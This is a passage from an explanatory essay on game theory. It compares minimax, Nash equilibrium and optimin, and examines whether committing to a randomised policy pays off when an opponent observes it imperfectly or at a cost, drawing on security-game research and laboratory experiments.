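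In their example, an organisation is planning a trip. It can take a dangerous route with protection for 50,000, take that route unprotected, or pay 100,000 for a safe route. If it uses single estimates of the attacker's payoffs and beliefs, the equilibrium policy is to take the safe route. But the attacker's expected utility is 1.001 from attacking a protected trip and 1 from staying away, so a slight change in the estimates would reverse the prediction that the attacker will attack a protected trip.

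Ríos Insua and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of estimates from plausible ranges. Protection was the equilibrium policy in about 45 per cent of them, the safe route in 31 per cent and the unprotected route in 24 per cent. They then used distributions over the same ranges to simulate the attacker, who attacked a protected trip with probability 0.406 and an unprotected one with probability 0.764. The organisation's expected utilities were −14.7 with protection, −81.2 without it and −20.1 on the safe route, so protection was best. It remained best in all 100 further tests with differently shaped distributions.

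Those tests kept the ranges fixed, so they couldn't show what would happen if the attacker's true payoffs lay outside them. A break-even probability is a more direct check. The organisation's utility with protection is −29.67 if the attacker strikes and about −4.48 otherwise, so protection beats the safe route if the chance of an attack is below about 0.62. The organisation can ask whether any reasonable view of the attacker would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 0.41 to 0.62, without defending every distribution in the model.

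A policy can also be fragile because it only just deters the attacker. Ekin and colleagues consider an organisation choosing among ten levels of computer security. Each level costs 50,000 euros more than the last, and a successful attack costs 7 million. With a single estimate of the attacker's preferences, level 8 is just enough to deter an attack, so it is the equilibrium policy. When they varied the attacker's preferences and beliefs 10,000 times, level 8 was best in only 25 per cent of cases and level 9 in 42 per cent. In the worst case, keeping level 8 gave up 42.5 per cent of the best expected utility.

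The cause is the attacker's taste for risk, which the single estimate sets at 1. Level 8 deters the attacker only up to a value of about 1.15, while level 9 works up to about 2.1. When the organisation treats every value from 0 to 2 as equally likely, it chooses level 9, because deterring attackers whom level 8 might not is worth the extra 50,000 euros. Level 9 also remained the best choice when Ekin and colleagues made the organisation much less certain of the attacker's beliefs.

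If the best policy still varies across reasonable assumptions, Ríos Insua and colleagues advise gathering more information and, failing that, choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the remaining distributions. The shop owner might be unsure whether the highest possible loot value is 60, 200 or somewhere in between. One guard is best if that value is below 140. At 200, one guard costs 39.5 on average and two cost 35, so hiring one has a regret of 4.5. At 60, one guard would deter every burglar, so hiring two has a regret of 15. One guard has the smaller maximum regret, so the owner can hire one without settling on a single distribution.

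## Whether the two sides' interests are opposed

In the tax example, −2.25 was both the authority's best guarantee and the level to which the trader could hold it. The two match because of the *minimax theorem*, von Neumann's 1928 result for finite two-player games with randomisation:

max over x of min over y of u₁(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u₁(x, y).

Here x and y are the first and second movers' randomised strategies. The left side is the best expected payoff the first mover can guarantee, and the right side is the expected payoff to which the second mover can limit the first. Both equal v, the *value* of the game.

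### Why the rules agree in a zero-sum game

Suppose x\* guarantees the first mover at least v, and y\* limits it to at most v. If the two sides play x\* and y\*, the first mover gets exactly v. It can't gain by leaving x\*, because it can't get more than v against y\*. In a zero-sum game, the second mover can't gain by leaving y\* either, because it gains only what the first mover loses, and x\* guarantees the first mover at least v. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

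Conversely, the first mover's policy in any Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a minimax policy. The second mover is keeping the first mover's payoff as low as it can against that policy, so the first mover gets only what the policy guarantees, which is at most v. But the first mover is also doing as well as it can against the second mover's strategy, so it gets at least v. Its policy must therefore guarantee v. If there are several equilibria, they all give the first mover v, and it can use its policy from one even if the second mover is using its strategy from another.

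The first mover also loses nothing if the second mover sees the randomised policy, because the guarantee already allows for the most damaging response. As in the tax example, only the result of each draw has to stay secret.

### An enemy with its own priorities

The two sides' payoffs must be opposed, meaning that whenever the first mover prefers one gamble on the possible outcomes to another, the second mover prefers the reverse. An enemy's preferences often don't meet this condition. The payoffs don't have to add to exactly zero, because each player's scale is arbitrary.

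The attacker in Guo and colleagues' patrol game is hostile, but the sites it most wants to attack aren't the ones where an attack hurts the defender most. A minimax defender sends the patrol to sites 1, 2 and 3 about 89 per cent of the time, largely to protect site 1. This guarantees the defender a payoff of 0.77, which is what it gets when the attacker strikes site 4. Under the policy that takes the attacker's priorities into account, the attacker still strikes site 4, but the defender gets about 8.8 because the patrol is there more often.

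### When equilibrium pays no more than the guarantee

Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, credits the following game to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. The second mover doesn't see the policy. Each cell lists the first mover's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the first mover plays T with probability x, the second mover gets 1 − x from L and x from R. It is willing to randomise only if these payoffs are equal, so x must be 1/2 in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second mover plays L one third of the time, which makes T and B worth 2/3 each to the first mover.

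The minimax calculation uses the first mover's own payoffs. Playing T with probability x gives the first mover an expected payoff of 2x against L and 1 − x against R. These are equal at x = 1/3, so playing T one third of the time guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3.

| First mover's policy | Payoff against L | Payoff against R | Payoff against the equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: T half the time | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
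| Minimax: T one third of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both policies earn the first mover 2/3 if the second mover plays its part of the equilibrium, but only the minimax policy guarantees that payoff whatever the second mover does. The fair coin only makes the second mover indifferent between its options. Similarly, the second mover can guarantee its own equilibrium payoff of 1/2 by playing L half the time instead of the equilibrium one third.

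In *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, Harsanyi (1966) sought a theory that gives a definite solution to every kind of game. He called games like this one unprofitable because equilibrium gives the players no more than they could guarantee alone. He held that players should use their minimax strategies in these games, since they can then secure the same payoff without depending on the other player.

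Aumann and Maschler were less sure when they discussed the problem in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), alongside a separate objection about games played in stages. According to Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, they didn't know what to recommend, though minimax seemed preferable to them. By 1985 Aumann was firmer, remarking that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted by Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests ...*).

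A defender of equilibrium can reply that the second mover will think about this too. A second mover who expects the minimax policy expects 2/3 from L and 1/3 from R, so it plays L. A first mover who foresees L should play T and collect 2. But a second mover who foresees T would play R, which makes B the better choice, and so on. Only the equilibrium strategies give neither side a reason to change.

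This reply shows that players who correctly predict each other can't both be playing minimax. But it doesn't give the first mover a good reason to toss a fair coin. If the chance of L is above 1/3, the coin beats the minimax policy on average, but always playing T does better. If the chance is below 1/3, always playing B is best. At exactly 1/3, every policy earns the same. So no belief about the second mover makes the coin better than all the alternatives, and the coin lacks the minimax policy's guarantee. Sorin likewise finds no strong argument for the equilibrium strategies if the game is played only once.

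*Some interesting properties of maximin strategies* (Pruzhansky, 2011) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for minimax and equilibrium strategies to yield the same expected payoffs in games with a *completely mixed* equilibrium, where every player uses every action with positive probability. With two players, the first mover's guarantee equals its payoff in that equilibrium exactly when some policy earns it the same amount against every action of the second mover. In Aumann and Maschler's game, playing T one third of the time does this.

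In the game of Chicken, one action gives the first mover 4 if the second mover gives way and 0 otherwise. The other action gives 2 if the second mover gives way and 1 otherwise. Every policy therefore gives the first mover a higher payoff when the second mover gives way. The first mover's expected payoff in the completely mixed equilibrium is 4/3, but the most the first mover can guarantee is 1.

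Even where the condition holds, a small change to the game can break it. Ismail took a game equivalent to Aumann and Maschler's, in which the first mover gets 3 under either rule and the second mover gets 4. Ismail then gave each player an extra action called "trick", which gives 0 to whoever uses it and a tiny loss to the other player, unless that player uses it too. The second mover would have to give up an expected 4 to use it. But under the minimax rule, the first mover must still guard against it, and can avoid the tiny loss only by playing trick too. The first mover's guaranteed payoff falls from 3 to 0, while the original equilibrium survives. Harsanyi's advice therefore depends on there being no response that would hurt both sides.

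### When both sides want the same thing

Suppose two people get 4 each if they both go to the park, 2 each if they both go to the station, and nothing if they miss each other. A minimax first mover goes to the park one third of the time, because this guarantees an average of 4/3. Even a second mover who sees these odds and wants to help can't raise the average, which is 4/3 at either place. Always going to the park is better on average if the chance that the other person goes there is above one third.

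Minimax can lead to the best outcome for both sides when they share interests. In a game that Hargreaves Heap and Seven list as Harmony, one action gives the first mover a payoff of 4 or 3, and the other gives 2 or 1. A first mover following minimax picks the first action. If the second mover does the same, both get 4, the highest payoff for each.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both follow minimax, neither cooperates and each gets 2. To do better, each has to accept the risk of getting 1. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, argues more generally that players can sometimes improve on minimax, but only with restraint and cooperation.

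### What happens when both sides play safe

Hargreaves Heap and Seven asked whether people who treat every situation as zero-sum harm themselves when it isn't. They found games in which minimax players do better than equilibrium players, contrary to the familiar economic argument that such people do harm themselves and that competition should gradually eliminate anyone who fails to maximise. The table shows one player's payoffs in such a game. The game is symmetric, so the other player's payoffs follow the same pattern.

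| | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Plays y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Plays z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and gets 5.75 on average. The minimax strategy is to play y five-eighths of the time and z otherwise, which guarantees an average of 5.5. But two minimax players get 6.125 each, because neither is trying to hurt the other. When a minimax player meets an equilibrium player, the minimax player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. If everyone is equally likely to meet each kind of player, minimax players do better.

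This result compares populations, but a single first mover faces a different choice. If the first mover knows that the other player uses minimax, it can always play y and get 7.625, compared with 6.125 from minimax. If the other player uses its equilibrium strategy, minimax can't do better than the first mover's own equilibrium strategy, by the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In this game, the two strategies give the first mover the same payoff.

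Hargreaves Heap and Seven also give a game in which a player who best responds to minimax gets 7, while the minimax player gets 8. The best responder has still chosen well despite getting less than the other player, because copying the minimax player would have brought only 6.

Their economic examples show how much the outcome depends on the other side. In the first, two firms choose how much to produce, up to a capacity limit. In the second, two sides divide their resources between arms and production, then share the total output in proportion to their arms. In the third, each side pays for a safeguard, and either safeguard can protect both. The table gives the first mover's payoffs for particular numerical values.

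| Situation | Both use minimax | Both play equilibrium | First mover uses minimax, other plays equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with capacity 6 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Firms with capacity 9 | 13.5 | 16 | 9.75 |
| Arms and production | 58.6 | 50 | 49.2 |
| Shared protection | 50 | 44.4 | 41.7 |

(For the firms, the price is 18 minus total output and each unit costs 6. Each side in the arms example has 100 to divide. In the last example, protection is worth 100 to each side, and a safeguard that works with probability x costs 100x².)

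A minimax firm assumes that its rival will produce as much as it can, so it cuts its own output. If both firms do this, the price rises and both can profit, at their customers' expense. With the looser capacity limit, they cut too far. In the arms example, each side prepares for a fully armed opponent and concludes that matching it isn't worthwhile, which leaves more resources for production. In the protection example, each side assumes that the other will do nothing, so neither relies on the other's safeguard. But in all four cases, a first mover does worse than in equilibrium if it is the only side using minimax.

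Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which each player has three actions and ranks the nine outcomes without ties. They didn't allow randomisation. In the 20,160 games with exactly one Nash equilibrium, minimax led to the same outcome in 72.72 per cent. Both players did better with equilibrium in 23.42 per cent and with minimax in 3.86 per cent. When the two rules led to different outcomes, equilibrium was therefore better for both players about six times as often as minimax. The count gives every game equal weight, though, and some of these games may occur more often than others in real situations.

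When a game has several equilibria, the players also have to settle on the same one. In one example, two equilibria have payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5), but both players get 0 if they follow different equilibria. If all four combinations are equally likely, each player averages 1.75, less than the 2 that either could have guaranteed.

In a game with two actions each, minimax can't give both players more than every equilibrium does. Hargreaves Heap and Seven proved that this becomes possible once one player has a third action, and that it can survive small changes in the payoffs. They also showed that the players' incentives don't determine which rule gives higher payoffs. A bonus or penalty that depends only on the other player's action doesn't affect which of a player's own actions is best. It therefore leaves the equilibria unchanged, but it can change the players' guaranteed payoffs and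 the payoffs from minimax. In two games that differ only in this way, the equilibrium payoff is 5.25 in both, while the payoff when both players use minimax is 6 in one and 5 in the other.

A player who tries to hurt the other side has less to gain. Hargreaves Heap and Seven call self-protection "maximin" and use "minimax" for a strategy that holds the other player's best possible payoff as low as possible. When both players use minimax, neither gets more than it would in even its worst Nash equilibrium.

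### Ignoring responses that would hurt the second mover

Ismail's proposal keeps the caution of minimax but drops the assumption that the second mover might harm itself to cause damage. Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, calls it *optimin*, a development of the earlier "maximin equilibrium". The players consider a possible agreement (a, b), which nothing forces them to keep. The first mover values it at

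v₁(a, b) = the minimum of u₁(a, b′), over b itself and every b′ with u₂(a, b′) > u₂(a, b).

The first mover values an agreement at the worst payoff it could get if it kept the agreement and the second mover either kept it too or broke it for a gain. The second mover values the agreement in the same way. An agreement is an optimin point if no other agreement raises one player's value without lowering the other's.

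In Ismail's main example, the first mover's payoff comes first.

| | Second mover plays Left | Second mover plays Center | Second mover plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover plays Top | 100, 100 | 100, 105 | 0, 0 |
| First mover plays Middle | 105, 100 | 95, 95 | 0, 210 |
| First mover plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 210, 0 | 5, 5 |

Without randomisation, every policy guarantees a payoff of 0, so minimax does not favour any of them. The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, where each side gets 5. The optimin point is Top and Left. The second mover could gain by switching to Center, but the first mover would still get 100. Switching to Right would reduce the second mover's payoff by 100, so optimin excludes it.

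Ismail (2022), in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, proved that for every Nash equilibrium there is an optimin point at which each player's value is at least as high as its equilibrium payoff. No player can gain by deviating from a Nash equilibrium, so each player's value there equals its payoff. If the equilibrium isn't itself an optimin point, some optimin point has values at least as high for every player. Ismail also calls it well known that minimax strategies can't make both players better off than a Nash equilibrium. They do in Hargreaves Heap and Seven's first game, but the proof about optimin doesn't depend on that claim. *Super-Nash Performance* (2025), the journal version, adds that optimin and Nash equilibrium coincide in two-player games whose payoffs always add up to the same total.

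The evidence for optimin comes from experiments in which people cooperate more than equilibrium predicts. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, plus a reward r for the player who named it and minus r for the other. In the only Nash equilibrium, both name 2, whatever the size of r. In experiments, people's choices tend towards 100 when r is small and towards 2 when it is large.

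Optimin predicts this change. Suppose both players agree on 100 and r is 2. Among fixed choices, the only profitable way to break the agreement is to name 99, which leaves the other player with 97. If r is 50, a player can profit by naming 51, which leaves the other with 1, less than the 2 each would get by agreeing on 2.

Ismail applies the same reasoning to a prisoner's dilemma repeated 100 times. In each round, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, both defect in every round and get 100 each in total. If both instead agree to start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, Ismail says that a player who keeps the agreement is sure of 297, because the other can gain only by defecting in the last round. However, the other can also gain by defecting once earlier,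 cooperating again and then defecting in the last round, which leaves the player who keeps the agreement with 296. The amount at stake shrinks as the end approaches, which fits the decline in cooperation seen in experiments.

Optimin also predicts cooperation in games like Rosenthal's stop-or-go game, provided the total payoff grows and there are at least four turns. But Rosenthal's theory of mistakes predicts continued play there too, so these results don't show that people reason as optimin assumes. Ismail acknowledges that no single way of reasoning is likely to explain all human behaviour.

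For a first mover, the main weakness of optimin is that its guarantee depends on what the second mover expects. In the three-by-three game, the first mover could break the agreement by playing Middle to get 105. A second mover who expects this will play Right, hoping to get 210. If the first mover has kept the agreement and played Top, both get 0. The second mover didn't mean to harm itself, but the first mover still gets the outcome that optimin ruled out.

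Optimin also ignores how much the second mover would lose by making a bad response. In Rosenthal's game, it recommends relying on the second mover because that player would lose 0.25 by picking l. The recommendation would be the same if that loss were a hundredth as large, although the first mover would still risk losing 6.75.

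## Whether the second mover sees the policy

In Conitzer's game, the first mover gives up its better row because the second mover sees that choice and switches columns. A hidden policy can't cause that switch, because the second mover responds to the policy it expects, and the first mover can change its policy without changing that expectation.

### Going first without being seen

A first mover whose policy is hidden is playing a simultaneous game. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that if an attacker has no chance of observing the defender's policy, the equilibria are the same whether the defender acts first or both act at the same time.

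In Aumann and Maschler's game, the first mover gets about 50 per cent more with a visible policy than with a hidden one. The second mover picks L if it sees that the first mover plays T less than half the time. A first mover who visibly commits to T 49 per cent of the time therefore gets 2 × 0.49 = 0.98, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium when the policy is hidden. Just promising to play T 49 per cent of the time wouldn't help, because if the second mover believed the promise, the first mover would do better to break it.

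### Bagwell's example

The second mover may also see the policy imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. The payoffs below are from Bagwell's example, as Turocy (2016) restates them in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The letters stand for the economists Stackelberg and Cournot, and the first mover's payoff comes first.

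| | Second mover plays S | Second mover plays C |
|---|---|---|
| First mover plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| First mover plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The second mover wants to match the first mover's action. C is better than S for the first mover whatever the second mover does, so in the simultaneous game both play C and get 4. If the second mover sees the first mover's action before choosing, the first mover can get 5 by playing S, because the second mover will then play S too.

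Suppose the second mover sees only a signal, s or c, which is wrong one time in a hundred. Could the first mover still play S for certain while the second mover copies the signal?

A second mover who is certain that the first mover played S will treat the signal c as an error. Its best response is therefore S after either signal. Since the first mover's action then has no effect on the response, the first mover would rather play C and get 6, so no equilibrium has the first mover playing S for certain. If the first mover instead plays C for certain, the second mover plays C after either signal, and the first mover has no reason to switch, because S would bring 3 instead of 4. This is the only equilibrium without randomisation.

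The argument holds even if the signal is wrong only one time in a million. With perfect observation, the signal c never follows S, so Bayes's rule doesn't determine what a second mover who was certain of S should believe after seeing c. Subgame perfection requires the second mover to respond to c with C, which deters the first mover from playing C. With any noise, c sometimes follows S, so Bayes's rule applies and a second mover who was certain of S stays certain after seeing c.

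### A randomised equilibrium near the commitment outcome

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends crucially on leaving out randomised strategies. Let ε be the chance of a wrong signal and x the probability that the first mover plays S. After the signal c, the second mover is indifferent between its actions when S and C are equally likely:

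xε = (1 − x)(1 − ε), which gives x = 1 − ε.

With 1 per cent noise, the first mover plays S 99 per cent of the time. A c signal is then as likely to be a true report of C as a false report of S, so the second mover is willing to act sometimes as if the first mover had played C.

The first mover must be indifferent too. Whichever action it chooses, it gets 2 more if the second mover plays S, and C is worth 1 more than S against either response. Playing S must therefore raise the chance of the response S by one half. If the second mover always plays S after s, and plays S with probability r after c, this requires

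(1 − 2ε)(1 − r) = 1/2.

With 1 per cent noise, r is about 0.49 and the first mover's expected payoff is about 4.99, almost the full 5. Turocy found that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is right at least 75 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent accuracy, the first mover still gets 4.5. The game has another randomised equilibrium, in which the first mover plays S only 1 per cent of the time and gets about 4.01.

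Bagwell agrees with van Damme and Hurkens on the mathematics but not on which equilibrium to expect. A defender of Bagwell can point out that in the randomised equilibrium each player is indifferent, and so has no positive reason to keep to the required odds, whereas in the equilibrium where both play C, each would lose by switching. According to *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), van Damme and Hurkens answered that nobody had justified ignoring randomised equilibria, and they proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one close to the commitment outcome.

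The advantage of commitment is more secure when the second mover is slightly unsure which actions the first mover can take. Suppose 2 per cent of first movers can play only C, and the others play S. With 1 per cent noise, a c signal is right about two-thirds of the time, so the second mover strictly prefers to respond with C. An ordinary first mover then gets 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so it plays S and nobody needs to randomise. Maggi's *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* studies noisy observation of a first mover with private information, and Korzhyk and colleagues cite it as showing that the advantage can survive without randomisation.

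Mistakes have a similar effect. If every first mover plays the wrong action by mistake 2 per cent of the time, the second mover should believe both signals, because mistakes are more common than false signals. The outcome in which both intend C then stops being an equilibrium as well. Bagwell's result holds only if the second mover is more certain of the first mover's choice than of the signal it sees, and first movers can seldom count on being that predictable.

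Whether the first mover keeps its advantage in larger games depends on the payoffs. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with slight noise. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of games in which this fails because the value of a commitment depends on prices that other people choose from a continuous range.

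### A second mover who doesn't look

A second mover may be able to see the policy perfectly, but only by spending money or time, such as on an inspection or a week of surveillance. A second mover who is already certain of the policy won't spend either to check it, and a first mover who knows that nobody will check can switch to C.

In Bagwell's example, randomising solves this problem too. Suppose the second mover must give up k to look, where k is less than one half. Looking gains the second mover 1 whenever the action is C, so if the first mover plays S with probability 1 − k, the average gain is k, which exactly offsets what the second mover gives up. If the second mover looks half the time and otherwise plays S, the first mover gets 5 from S and an average of (4 + 6)/2 = 5 from C, so it keeps the whole advantage of commitment.

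John Morgan and Felix Várdy studied costly observation experimentally in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (2004). Their later theoretical paper, *The Fragility of Commitment*, shows that in many standard games, including markets in which one firm sets its output before another, a small cost of observing the policy reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the policy were hidden. A firm that chooses from a continuous range of outputs usually has a single most profitable one, so it has no reason to randomise. Its rival can then predict the output without paying to observe it. The first mover regains its advantage if players make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones, as in Rosenthal's account of the stop-or-go game.

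The value of commitment also depends on what the second mover can observe. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy compare two kinds of competition. If the second mover can pay to see how much effort the first mover made, but not how well it worked, commitment loses all its value, however small the cost. If the second mover can pay to see how effective the effort was, commitment keeps its full value as long as the cost is small enough. This makes sense because a second mover can often predict effort but not luck, so seeing how effective the effort was still tells it something new.

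Some second movers would rather not see the policy. In Bagwell's example, the second mover gets 2 if it sees the action clearly and 4 if everyone knows that it can't. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people use this advantage. They ran a bargaining experiment in which one player could commit to not seeing the other's demand. Players learned to make this commitment, but only after a long time. Poulsen and Roos also found only weak evidence that the order of moves in time affects behaviour by itself.

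### Noise in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. If both players chose S, the first mover earned 4.80 marks and the second 2.40. If both chose C, the first mover earned 3.20 and the second 4.80. First movers wrote their choice on a sticker, put it in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the signal on the outside would be correct. Players kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice.

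| Chance of a wrong signal | Rounds | First movers | Chose S in first round | Chose S in last round | Both chose S, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 69% |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | 13 | 19 | 74% |
| 10% | 5 | 20 | 7 | 14 | 47% |
| 10% | 10 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 61% |

(Each session had as many second movers as first movers, 142 people in all. Decisions in the session without noise went on an ordinary sheet of paper.)

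With 10 per cent noise, most first movers began with C, as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts, but moved towards S as they gained experience. In the ten-round session, the same two people made all the C choices in the last three rounds, and they said afterwards that C seemed less risky. First movers chose S slightly more often with 1 per cent noise than with none. Huck and Müller suspected that people in the session without noise understood the game after two rounds and then got bored.

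The result arose mainly because second movers believed their signals. Across the three noisy sessions, they played S about 92 per cent of the time after s and C about 86 per cent of the time after c. At those rates, a first mover facing 10 per cent noise would earn about 4.30 marks on average from S and 3.89 from C.

These results count against the prediction that both sides play C, but they are weaker evidence for van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. Huck and Müller couldn't reject the hypothesis that experienced first movers chose S as often as the equilibrium predicts. But the equilibrium also predicts that second movers play S after c 49 per cent of the time with 1 per cent noise and 37.5 per cent with 10 per cent noise. They did so about 14 per cent of the time overall, and the final rounds that Huck and Müller used for the test contained only five c signals. It was sensible for second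 movers to believe a c signal, because in every noisy session first movers chose C more often than the signal was wrong. The players' behaviour looks more like the example with slips than like the precise randomisation the equilibrium requires.

### Guards and an attacker who may not be watching

Security agencies often don't know whether an attacker has studied their patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues asked whether a defender needs to know. In their *security games*, a defender assigns guards at random and an attacker picks one target. Each guard covers a *schedule*, a set of targets that one guard can protect together, such as the flights on a round trip. If a target is attacked, having covered it always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two sides may value the targets differently.

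They first showed that if the attacker can't see the policy, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that hold the attacker's best possible payoff as low as possible. Let aᵢ be the probability of an attack on target i, cᵢ the probability that a guard covers it, Dᵢ the defender's gain from covering it and Aᵢ the attacker's loss. The defender ranks its policies by the sum of aᵢcᵢDᵢ. Now imagine a zero-sum game in which the defender gains Aᵢ instead, and change the attack probabilities in proportion to Dᵢ/Aᵢ. The sum becomes

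Σ (aᵢDᵢ/Aᵢ) × cᵢ × Aᵢ = Σ aᵢcᵢDᵢ,

so the defender ranks its policies in the same order. The attacker's payoffs haven't changed, and it still attacks the same targets. The defender therefore has the same equilibrium strategies in both games, and it can use any of them without worrying about which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

Korzhyk and colleagues call these strategies minimax, but they can differ from the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff. Suppose the defender has one guard for two targets. If the attacker chooses target 1, the defender loses 0 with a guard there and 1 without. If the attacker chooses target 2, the defender loses 2 with a guard there and 3 without. The attacker gets 2 or 3 from target 1 and 0 or 1 from target 2, so it always attacks target 1. A defender who wants the highest guarantee guards target 2 and loses 1. Under the minimax strategy, the defender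 guards target 1, which reduces the attacker's payoff to 2 and the defender's loss to 0.

The central result is that every commitment policy is also a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover a schedule can also cover any part of it. To see why, suppose a commitment policy left the attacker with more than the lowest payoff the defender could hold it to. The defender could switch to a policy that holds the attacker to that payoff, then reduce coverage of the targets the attacker originally preferred until it only just preferred them again. Those targets would still have more coverage than at the start, so the defender would be better off, and the original policy can't have been the best. Reducing coverage of one target without affecting the others requires guards who can skip targets, the same freedom that made favourable tie-breaking safe in Guo and colleagues' patrol games.

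The next example lacks this freedom. A single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Attacker's payoff, no guard | Attacker's payoff, guard present | Defender's payoff, no guard | Defender's payoff, guard present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If the attacker can see the policy, the defender covers targets 1 and 2 just under half the time, because more coverage would make target 2 more attractive than target 1. The attacker then chooses target 1, and the defender gets nearly 9.5. If the attacker can't see the policy, the defender gains nothing by covering targets 3 and 4, because the attacker would never choose them. The defender therefore always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender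 covered targets 1 and 2 only half the time while the attacker expected them always to be covered, the defender would get −2.5.

If the guard could skip target 1, the defender could always cover target 2 and cover target 1 just under two-thirds of the time. This would be nearly the best policy whether or not the attacker was watching. But an attacker who saw the policy would choose target 1, giving the defender about 9.67, while in the equilibrium with a hidden policy the attacker would still choose target 2 and the defender would get −2. So under the theorem, the defender doesn't need to find out whether the attacker is watching before it chooses a policy, but being watched can still greatly increase its payoff.

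Checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport meet the condition because each covers a single place, but air marshals don't because they can't skip flights. Korzhyk and colleagues considered letting marshals travel as civilians on some flights. The marshals would then have to commit to doing nothing during a hijacking on those flights, and the attacker would have to believe that they would do nothing.

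### Several attacks at once

The theorem also fails if the attacker can hit more than one target, even when guards can cover any single target. Suppose the defender has one guard and the attacker can hit two of these three targets.

| Target | Attacker's payoff, no guard | Attacker's payoff, guard present | Defender's payoff, no guard | Defender's payoff, guard present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −11 | −10 |
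| 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster whether or not the guard is there, so guarding it is useful mainly as a deterrent. If the attacker can see the policy, the defender puts the guard on target 1 slightly more than two-thirds of the time and splits the rest evenly between targets 2 and 3. The attacker then prefers targets 2 and 3, and the defender loses about 5.

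If the attacker cannot see the defender's policy, the guard does not deter attacks. At least one of targets 2 and 3 has a probability of one half or more of being attacked, so moving the guard to that target saves at least 1.5 on average, while leaving it on target 1 saves at most 1. In equilibrium, the guard never covers target 1, the attacker always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5. If there is only one attack, the guard has no second target to save, and the commitment policy is also the Nash strategy.

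Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the two policies differ by generating 1,000 games with ten targets for each of many combinations of guards, schedules and attacks. The payoffs were random, as in Guo and colleagues' tests. With a single attack and schedules of two or three targets that guards couldn't split, the commitment policy they computed failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games. That share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew, which is encouraging for air marshals, who have many possible tours. With two or three attacks, failures were much more common across a wide range of settings.

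### A known chance of being seen

If the commitment and Nash policies differ, the first mover needs to estimate the chance that the second mover will see the policy. Korzhyk and colleagues proposed a model in which the second mover sees the whole randomised policy with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. If a commitment policy is also a Nash strategy, it is an equilibrium policy for every value of p.

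In Conitzer's game, a second mover who can't see the policy and expects U has the same effect as the type that always picks left, so the half-and-half policy is again better than U when p is above 1/4. The threshold is still 1/4 if the second mover picks right without seeing the policy, because U is worth 0.5 more than the half-and-half policy in either column. A second mover who knows p but can't see the policy can do this calculation too, and will then also be willing to pick right. A chance of being seen just above one in four is therefore enough to secure the full value of commitment.

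*Security Games* (Korzhyk, 2013) describes a game whose solution matches neither the commitment policy nor any Nash strategy, and shows that the first mover may have to choose at random among randomised policies. It also gives an iterative algorithm for solving such games.

The second mover might also learn the policy only roughly. Bizzotto and colleagues apply their work on partial commitment to cases where a mediator passes on information about the first mover's action. A firm whose rival learns only the range of its output faces the same limits on its payoff as a firm that can promise only a range.

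## Whether the second mover can be predicted

A second mover can see the policy perfectly and still pick a response that leaves it worse off. In Rosenthal's game, relying on the second mover gives the first mover a higher expected payoff only if the second mover makes this mistake less than once in 28 times. Several groups of economists have paid people to play the game, and their results show how often second movers make the mistake and what the first mover would have earned under each rule.

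### Beard and Beil's experiment

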